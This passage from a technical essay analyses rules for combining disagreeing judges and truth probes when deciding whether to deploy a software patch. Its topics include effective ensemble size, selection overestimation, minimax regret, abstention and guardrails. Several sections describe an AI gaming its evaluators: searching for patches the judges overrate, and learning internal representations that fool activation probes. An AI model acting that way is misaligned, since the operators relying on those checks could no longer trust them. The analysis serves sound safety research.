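A Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. Disagreement then raises the score, and the patch gets 0.847 at β = 0.2. The cautious version therefore needs the extra assumption that the company should guard against the worst plausible errors in its scores.

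### The effective number of judges

More members help less when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J judges (reward models or language models that score answers) whose errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of their mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

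[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Independent judges would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models from three model families were worth only about 1.5. They also cite an earlier analysis in which nine judges from seven families were worth about two. Exact duplicates are the extreme case, since any number of them is worth one judge.

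Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increases the error that remains after averaging. If an AI writes K answers and submits the one with the highest mean score, that score is expected to exceed the answer's true quality by at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. This bound leaves out any error shared by every answer to the question, and it assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The submitted answer's expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K answers is at most twice this bound.

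Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5. The bounds on the overestimate are:

| Judges | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The bound grows with the square root of log K, so searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises it by only 41%. That increase still outweighs the benefit of adding four judges, since the bound for five judges and 10,000 answers is higher than the bound for one judge and 100 answers.

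The bound also holds when an AI uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors remain centred on zero and equally well behaved given everything it has seen. An AI that has learned what the judges overrate will violate this condition.

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on 120 mathematics problems, with five judges and 32 answers per problem from a small language model. Perfect selection would have found a correct answer to about 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean found one for 10.0%, and selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty found one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single judge reached 7.5%. With so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed moderate differences between the rules. Using all five judges instead of one clearly reduced how much the scores overestimated the selected answers, but improved selection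 accuracy only modestly.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that watching for disagreement between judges can't detect errors that all the judges share.

Suppose every judge gives one patch 0.9 and another 0.7. These scores may be exactly right. Or the patches' true quality may be 0.6 and 1.0, with every judge overrating the first by 0.3 and underrating the second by 0.3. Choosing the first patch is right in the first case and wrong in the second, but the scores are the same in both, so no one can tell the cases apart using any statistic calculated from the scores alone.

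In the general proof, we likewise add to the true quality any amount that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, and subtract it from every judge's error, which leaves every score unchanged. Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between judges, and averaging already reduces that part. Disagreement can therefore be zero when the mean is wrong, if the judges share an error, and large independent errors make it high even though the mean may be accurate.

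Detecting a shared error requires outside information or an assumption about how the errors arise. If the outside information comes from a single stronger judge, that judge's own mistakes look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. If it overrates an answer by 0.2, every other judge appears to underrate it by 0.2. Two outside judges with independent errors can solve this problem. Researchers measure each panel member's error against both and multiply the two results, so that the outside judges' own mistakes cancel out on average.

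Independent outside judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The researchers also tried to use the method to guarantee a limit on selection error for the mathematics problems, where they could check the answers directly. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to rule anything out, and a useful one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

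### From reward scores to truth probabilities

None of these studies optimised against truth probes. The effective number of judges and the proof about shared errors still apply to probes, because both depend only on how errors combine. Probes that read the same model's activations probably resemble the ensembles with shared pretraining, which were less diverse than those with separate pretraining in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

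The comparison between the mean and the minimum transfers less well. Most of the ensembles consisted of reward models with the same target but different random errors, which favours averaging. If B tracks truth while A and C track human opinion, averaging doesn't cancel the errors that A and C share. The minimum still gives protection, provided B doesn't overrate the patch.

Calibrated probabilities have one advantage over reward scores when combined, which is that they share a scale from 0 to 1. This also limits how much a single fooled probe can raise an average. Reward models learn only which of two answers is better, so each can have a different zero point for every question. Taking the minimum of such scores is meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training to fix this.

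Best-of-n sampling needs only a ranking, so if every judge overrates all the answers to a question by the same amount, the same answer is still chosen. But if a company deploys patches that score above 0.92, the same error can push every version of a bad patch over the threshold.

The blended score is also not a probability, because at β = 0.2 the formula gives 0.332 for "safe" and 0.153 for "unsafe", which sum to 0.485 rather than 1. The company should therefore apply the formula to the losses in its table, with the signs reversed so that the opponent makes losses larger. Under the moderate weights, the company would hold the patch back when β is above about 3.6 loss units and escalate when it is lower.

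Training an AI directly against probes adds a risk that ordinary reward models don't have. A reward model scores the finished answer, but a probe may read the activations of the model being trained. That model could learn to represent unsafe patches in a way that the probes score highly, without changing the patches themselves. Running the probes on a separate, unchanging model avoids this, although the AI can still search for patches that fool the probes.

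Patches are easier to check than open-ended answers because the company eventually learns whether a patch caused an outage or opened a security hole. Those outcomes can reveal an error that all the probes share, but the company should collect them from patches that a search selected. If one unsafe patch in 1,000 gets a safe score from A, a sample of 200 ordinary unsafe patches has only an 18% chance of including one.

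## Matching the rule to the stakes

When no AI is searching for high scores, averaging and the worst-case rule often lead to the same action. Whether they do depends on the losses and on whether a reviewer is available. Here are three loss patterns for a patch that A, B and C score at 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80:

- *One-sided harm.* Deploying an unsafe patch loses 100, holding back a safe one loses 10 and escalating loses 8, as in the loss table used so far.
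- *Two-sided harm.* The losses are 100, 60 and 30. Attackers might already be exploiting the bug that the patch fixes, so any delay is expensive.
- *Equal stakes.* The losses are 10, 10 and 6. The patch might be for a minor internal tool.

### Comparing the rules

The number after each action is the figure that the rule minimises. The two averages minimise the expected loss, and the worst-case rule minimises the greatest expected loss under any candidate. The last column is for minimax regret, a rule explained below.

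| Losses | Reviewer available | Average, moderate weights | Average, steep weights | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Yes | Hold back, 6.65 | Deploy, 6.85 | Escalate, 8 | Hold back, 4.5 |
| One-sided | No | Hold back, 6.65 | Deploy, 6.85 | Hold back, 9.5 | Hold back, 4.5 |
| Two-sided | Yes | Escalate, 30 | Deploy, 6.85 | Escalate, 30 | Escalate, 25 |
| Two-sided | No | Deploy, 33.5 | Deploy, 6.85 | Hold back, 57 | Hold back, 52 |
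| Equal | Yes | Deploy, 3.35 | Deploy, 0.69 | Escalate, 6 | Escalate, 5.5 |
| Equal | No | Deploy, 3.35 | Deploy, 0.69 | Deploy, 9 | Deploy, 8 |

When both deploying and holding back can cause harm and a reviewer is available, the moderate average favours escalation, because its loss of 30 is less than the expected loss of 33.5 from deploying or 39.9 from holding back. The worst-case rule also favours escalation. Without a reviewer, the average favours deploying, but the worst-case rule favours holding back, because holding back loses at most 57 (under A) while deploying could lose 90 (under B).

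With equal stakes, averaging leads to deployment because 0.665 is above 0.5. The worst-case rule leads to escalation, even though a reviewer who costs 6 is not worth calling at any single probability. The better of deploying and holding back has an expected loss of at most 5, which occurs at 0.5, so no set of weights would justify the review. If the company could install the patch on half of its servers, and losses were proportional to the number of servers, it would lose 5 under every candidate and would not need the reviewer.

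A rule that abstains whenever the candidates' verdicts differ would escalate under all three loss patterns, because B is below 0.5 and the others are above it.

### Minimax regret

An action's regret under a candidate is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best action under the same candidate. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest. These are the regrets for one-sided harm:

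| Action | Under A | Under B | Under C | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 89 | 12 | 89 |
| Hold back | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Escalate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The company should hold the patch back, although under the worst-case rule it would escalate. If A is right, holding back loses 9.5, but the best action would still lose 5, so only 4.5 of the loss is avoidable. If B is right, escalating loses 8, which is 7 more than holding back.

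The economist Charles Manski favours minimax regret for choosing medical treatments and climate policies when several theories fit the data equally well. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that a decision-maker in this position need not accept one theory and reject the rest. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret is unaffected by losses that no action can avoid. Suppose one candidate implied that the company's main server was about to fail whatever anyone did, at a loss of 1,000. Every action would then have a greatest loss of 1,000, so the worst-case rule would rank them all equally. Under that candidate every action would have zero regret, so the candidate would not affect the choice under minimax regret. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) describes a related problem in medicine, where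 typically every decision rule satisfies the worst-case criterion if both treatments could be arbitrarily bad.

If the company can only deploy or hold back, minimax regret amounts to acting on the midpoint of the range. Let the range run from l to u, with holding back best at l and deploying best at u. With one-sided harm, the two greatest regrets are

- for deploying: 100(1 − l) − 10l = 100 − 110l
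- for holding back: 10u − 100(1 − u) = 110u − 100

Holding back has the smaller maximum regret when the interval's midpoint, (l + u)/2, is below 100/110, or 0.909, the usual cutoff for a single probability. The midpoint for the patch is 0.525, so the company holds back with one-sided harm (cutoff 0.909) or two-sided harm (cutoff 0.625) and deploys with equal stakes (cutoff 0.5). *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) derives a similar midpoint rule for deciding whom to treat. The midpoint rule needs no weights, but it doesn't use C's probability or any evidence that B is implausible.

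If the company can install the patch on some servers and not others, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture when neither action is best under every candidate. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the greatest regret of the best mixture as M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the greatest regrets of the two actions. With two-sided harm, these are 84 for deploying and 52 for holding back. Patching 38% of the servers has a greatest regret of 32, compared with 52 for patching none.

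The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding a bad option can change the choice among the others. Suppose the company could also rush the patch onto every server overnight, gaining 10 if it is safe and losing 150 if it is not. Under A, this has an expected loss of −2, the lowest of any option, so regret under A is now measured against it. The greatest regret rises to 11.5 for holding back and 10 for escalating, so the company should now escalate, even though it would never choose the rushed rollout. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that this is no reason to reject the rule. If minimax regret selects a single action, no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some.

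Statisticians still disagree about which rule is best. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses the worst-case rule for choosing a series of treatments. It rejects subjective weights because they bring back assumptions the method was meant to avoid. It also rejects minimax regret because comparing every plan with every other prevents a step-by-step calculation. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the worst-case rule "intentionally ultra-conservative" and points out that an action whose largest possible regret is small is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

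### Unequal losses already make an average cautious

Under the moderate weights, the company considers the patch about twice as likely to be safe as unsafe. With one-sided harm, it still holds the patch back, because deploying an unsafe patch is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one. It would do the same at any probability of safety up to 0.80.

If the weights are right and the candidates are calibrated, the action that the average favours has the smallest expected loss. The worst-case rule can therefore reduce expected losses only if the weights or the probabilities are wrong. If a company considers a disaster worse than its loss table implies, it should raise the disaster's loss in the table above 100.

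If the company uses the steep weights and deploys when the moderate weights are right, its expected loss is 33.5, which is 26.9 more than necessary. If it uses the moderate weights and holds back when the steep weights are right, it loses only 2.5 more than necessary. If it escalates, as the worst-case rule advises, it loses 1.35 more than necessary in the first case and 1.15 more in the second. Accepting this small extra loss to avoid the large one is worthwhile only if a mistake like the first is reasonably likely.

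One way to judge this is to vary B's weight until the decision changes. In this table, A and C share the rest of the weight in the ratio of 5 to 2, as they do under the moderate weights:

| Losses | Deploy if B's weight is | Escalate if it is | Hold back if it is | Without a reviewer, deploy if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Never | Below 13% | Above 13% | Never |
| Two-sided | Below 26% | 26% to 50% | Above 50% | Below 35% |
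| Equal | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% | Below 50% |

If the harm is one-sided, the company would not deploy even if B had no weight, because A and C alone average 0.907. The worst-case rule can't prevent a reckless deployment here, because averaging would never lead to one.

The worst-case rule is most useful with the steep weights, which give C almost no influence. B's weight is 2%, and the company should stop deploying if it exceeds 3.4%. Justifying deployment would therefore require knowing B's weight to within a factor of 1.7, but the trusted labels provide no information about it because A and B agree on them. The case for deployment is weaker still if the steep weights came from a simplicity prior, because Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

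With two-sided harm, B's moderate weight of 30% is close to a cutoff whether or not a reviewer is available. With equal stakes, the same weight is 20 points from the only cutoff, so a large error in the weights would not change the decision to deploy.

### What experiments show about extra caution

No study appears to have compared averaging, the worst-case rule and ranges on truth probes. Guo and colleagues tested averages of probes from different layers. Bao and colleagues found that individual probes could filter out false answers from several that a model had generated.

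The closest comparison comes from Manchingal and colleagues, who used adapters instead of probes. In one test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost κ (kappa) points and abstaining scored 0. If the lower probability of an answer is P, the worst expected score for giving it is P − κ(1 − P). This is at least zero when P ≥ κ/(1 + κ). Raising κ made the Llama model answer fewer questions, but more accurately, on the conversational questions in CoQA:

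| Loss for a wrong answer (κ) | Lower probability required | Share answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 54% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 28% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 16% | 100% |

These figures also show how much caution can lower the score. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the matching cutoff of 0.80 earns 0.16 points per question. The loosest cutoff in the table would have earned 0.54 × (0.93 − 4 × 0.07), or about 0.35 points. The answers were right much more often than their lower probabilities suggested, so the worst-case rule excluded many answers worth giving. But these questions came with the correct text, and caution would probably help more when the text is misleading.

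Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give an example in which caution helped. An agent plans a drive using records of past trips. A short route crosses three hazardous cells, and about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A detour is safe but longer, and the rewards make the short route better on average. The researchers varied how often the records covered each hazardous cell and compared three agents:

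- An agent that used the best single estimate of each crash probability and maximised expected reward always took the short route.
- An agent that used the same estimates but concentrated on the worst outcomes took the short route while the records were sparse. If they contained no crash, it estimated the danger at zero.
- An agent that concentrated on the worst outcomes over a range of crash probabilities never crashed.

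The range contains every crash probability that fits the records nearly as well as the best estimate does. For example, if it includes every probability whose likelihood is at least a tenth of the maximum, its upper limit is 0.37 after five safe crossings and 0.045 after 50.

However, neither of the agents that crashed used an average. After five safe crossings, averaging over all crash probabilities with a uniform prior gives a 1/7 chance of crashing, or about 14%, not zero. So the experiment is good evidence against trusting a single estimate, but it does not show that a range is safer than a sensible average.

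Löhr and colleagues also separate two kinds of caution. The usual worst-case rule guards against having the wrong probabilities. Conditional value-at-risk guards against bad luck when the probabilities are right, by averaging the losses over only the worst share of cases. Suppose the company is sure that A is right but cares only about the worst 10% of cases. The patch is unsafe in 5% of all cases, which make up half of that worst 10%, so deploying has an average loss of 50 instead of 5. Holding back has a loss of 10 and escalating has a loss of 8, so the company should escalate, even though its candidates no longer disagree. Their combined rule has one setting for each kind of caution. With both off, it minimises expected loss under the best estimate, and with only caution about the probabilities on, it becomes the worst-case rule.

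Future tests on probes should compare the losses that result from following each rule, not just check whether an average beats the typical candidate. Manski points out, in connection with climate models, that algebra guarantees this result under squared error. If the patch is safe, A, B and C have an average squared error of 0.284, while their equal-weight average has a squared error of 0.147. If it is unsafe, the figures are 0.518 and 0.380.

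### A decision procedure

The company can work through these steps in order:

1. *Check whether the disagreement matters.* If one action is best at both ends of the range, take it.
2. *Price another trusted label.* Suppose the company could find out whether an earlier patch with the same three scores was safe. Under the moderate weights, the answer would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 with one-sided harm, 16.8 with two-sided harm and 1.7 with equal stakes. If the label costs less than that and will arrive in time, get it before deciding.
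3. *Look for a reversible option.* Suppose the company first installs the patch on a few servers, losing 2 through delay if it is safe and 5 if it is not. With one-sided harm, the expected loss is 3.0 under the moderate weights and at most 4.7 under any candidate. This beats the other three actions under all the rules in the first table. The trial also produces a new label. It fails if the fault would not show up in time, as with a hidden backdoor.
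4. *Compare the harm on each side.* If only deploying can do serious harm, caution is cheap. If holding back can too, the worst-case rule may simply pick the lesser of two disasters while ignoring how likely each is. The company should then use an average, or minimax regret if it can't defend any weights.
5. *Count the decisions.* For a single irreversible decision, there will be no chance to correct bad weights, which favours the worst-case rule if the harm is one-sided. Over many decisions, outcomes can correct the weights, while needless escalations add up. The company should then use an average and set a limit on the total risk, because one wrong candidate can cause errors on many patches at once.
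6. *Test the weights.* Find the smallest change in the weights that would change the action. If a reasonable person could defend that change, and the average favours something irreversible and dangerous, apply the worst-case rule to the plausible set. Otherwise follow the average.

If an AI has searched for patches that score well, weights learned from ordinary patches no longer apply, and the company should deploy only if every candidate gives a high enough probability. If someone else will make the decision, the company should report the range and each candidate's probability, so that person can follow the steps using their own losses.

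### When abstaining is best

Abstaining is still best when a reviewer costs less than the best alternative, the decision can wait, and the reviewer has information that the probes lack. It is also best when the company doubts that any of its candidate probes tracks the truth, because every rule for combining them would then use bad inputs.

But abstaining on any disagreement implicitly sets the stakes. Manchingal and colleagues found that their rule of answering only when one answer clearly beats the rest was almost equivalent to treating a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good. It differed from the rule with κ = 1 on only 9 of 2,250 prompts. The company's stakes are much higher. Compared with escalating, deploying a safe patch gains 8 and deploying an unsafe one loses 92, so κ is 11.5 and the lower probability must be at least 0.92 to deploy, not just above 0.5.

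Abstaining also can't remove errors the company can't detect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested abstention on questions that two language models answered with at least 95% confidence. Leaving out the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Asking the models again and checking for consistency identified errors hardly better than guessing did, because the models repeated the same invented answers.

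Some methods for abstaining guarantee a limit on the probability that a question leads to a wrong answer, counting abstentions as harmless. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers given. If a system answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

### When abstaining does harm

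Escalating can be worse than deploying if reviewers make many mistakes. In the case with two-sided harm, if the loss of 30 covers only the reviewer's time and the delay, escalating is worse under the moderate weights when the reviewer approves more than about 10% of unsafe patches.

A guardrail that blocks an AI's action can do harm too. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. It would check another AI's proposed actions in three steps:

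1. It lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The guardrail averages over theories about the world, but it treats interpretations of the safety rule almost as a worst-case rule would. It uses the probability that an action violates at least one interpretation, which can never be lower than the probability of violating any particular one. If an action has an independent 1% chance of violating each of 20 interpretations, it has about an 18% chance of violating at least one. A long list of far-fetched interpretations could therefore block almost everything, much as one absurd candidate can under the worst-case rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people, or hand a rejected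 task to a simpler AI that is certain to stay within narrow limits.

Their 2026 guardrail, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares the odds of harm from acting with those from abstaining. For the patch, the moderate weights give deploying a 0.335 probability of harm. Suppose the guardrail blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of harm:

| Probability of harm if the patch is held back | Change in odds, moderate average | Change in odds, B alone |
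|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.5 times as high, so block | 81 times as high, so block |
| 0.60 | About a third as high, so allow | 6 times as high, so block |

When inaction is dangerous, the average allows deployment but B still blocks it. Comparing deployment with inaction therefore doesn't remove the need for a rule to combine the candidates.

The odds also leave out the size of the harm. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.3% probability of harm triples the odds, as does going from 20% to 43%. If the harm causes a loss of 100, the first change adds 0.2 to the expected loss and the second adds 23. A limit on the increase in odds therefore can't replace a loss table.

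Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume in their framework that withholding is the cautious option. Where abstaining is itself risky, they say the threshold needs a separate analysis and an AI agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail blocks its plan. They also set one limit for each release and another for the total increase in risk over the whole deployment, compared with a system that always abstains. The company could likewise define a fallback, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, and list its losses beside those of the other actions.

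### What to record

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. A report that gave only the average of 0.665 would fit that description if the company could not defend its weights. A useful report contains enough information for somebody else to repeat the decision with different weights or losses. For the patch with one-sided harm, it could look like this:

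| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The patch causes no outage and opens no security hole within 30 days |
| Candidates' probabilities and best actions | A: 0.95, deploy. B: 0.10, hold back. C: 0.80, hold back or escalate |
| Weights and their source | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the prior and the labels used |
| Average and range | 0.665, and 0.10 to 0.95 |
| Losses | 100 for deploying an unsafe patch, 10 for holding back a safe one, 8 for escalating |
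| Rule and decision | Smallest expected loss under the average: hold back |
| What would change the decision | Escalate if B's weight falls below 13%, if a reviewer costs less than 6.65, or if an earlier patch with the same scores proves to have been safe. Deploy only if the average rises above 0.92 |

Manski similarly recommends that, in public policy, researchers list the possibilities that fit the evidence and society decide how much each outcome matters. A customer facing attacks could replace the losses with 100, 60 and 30 and see that it should escalate. A customer who thinks B deserves a weight of only 20% could see that holding back is still right with the original losses, but that the company should deploy if the harm is two-sided.
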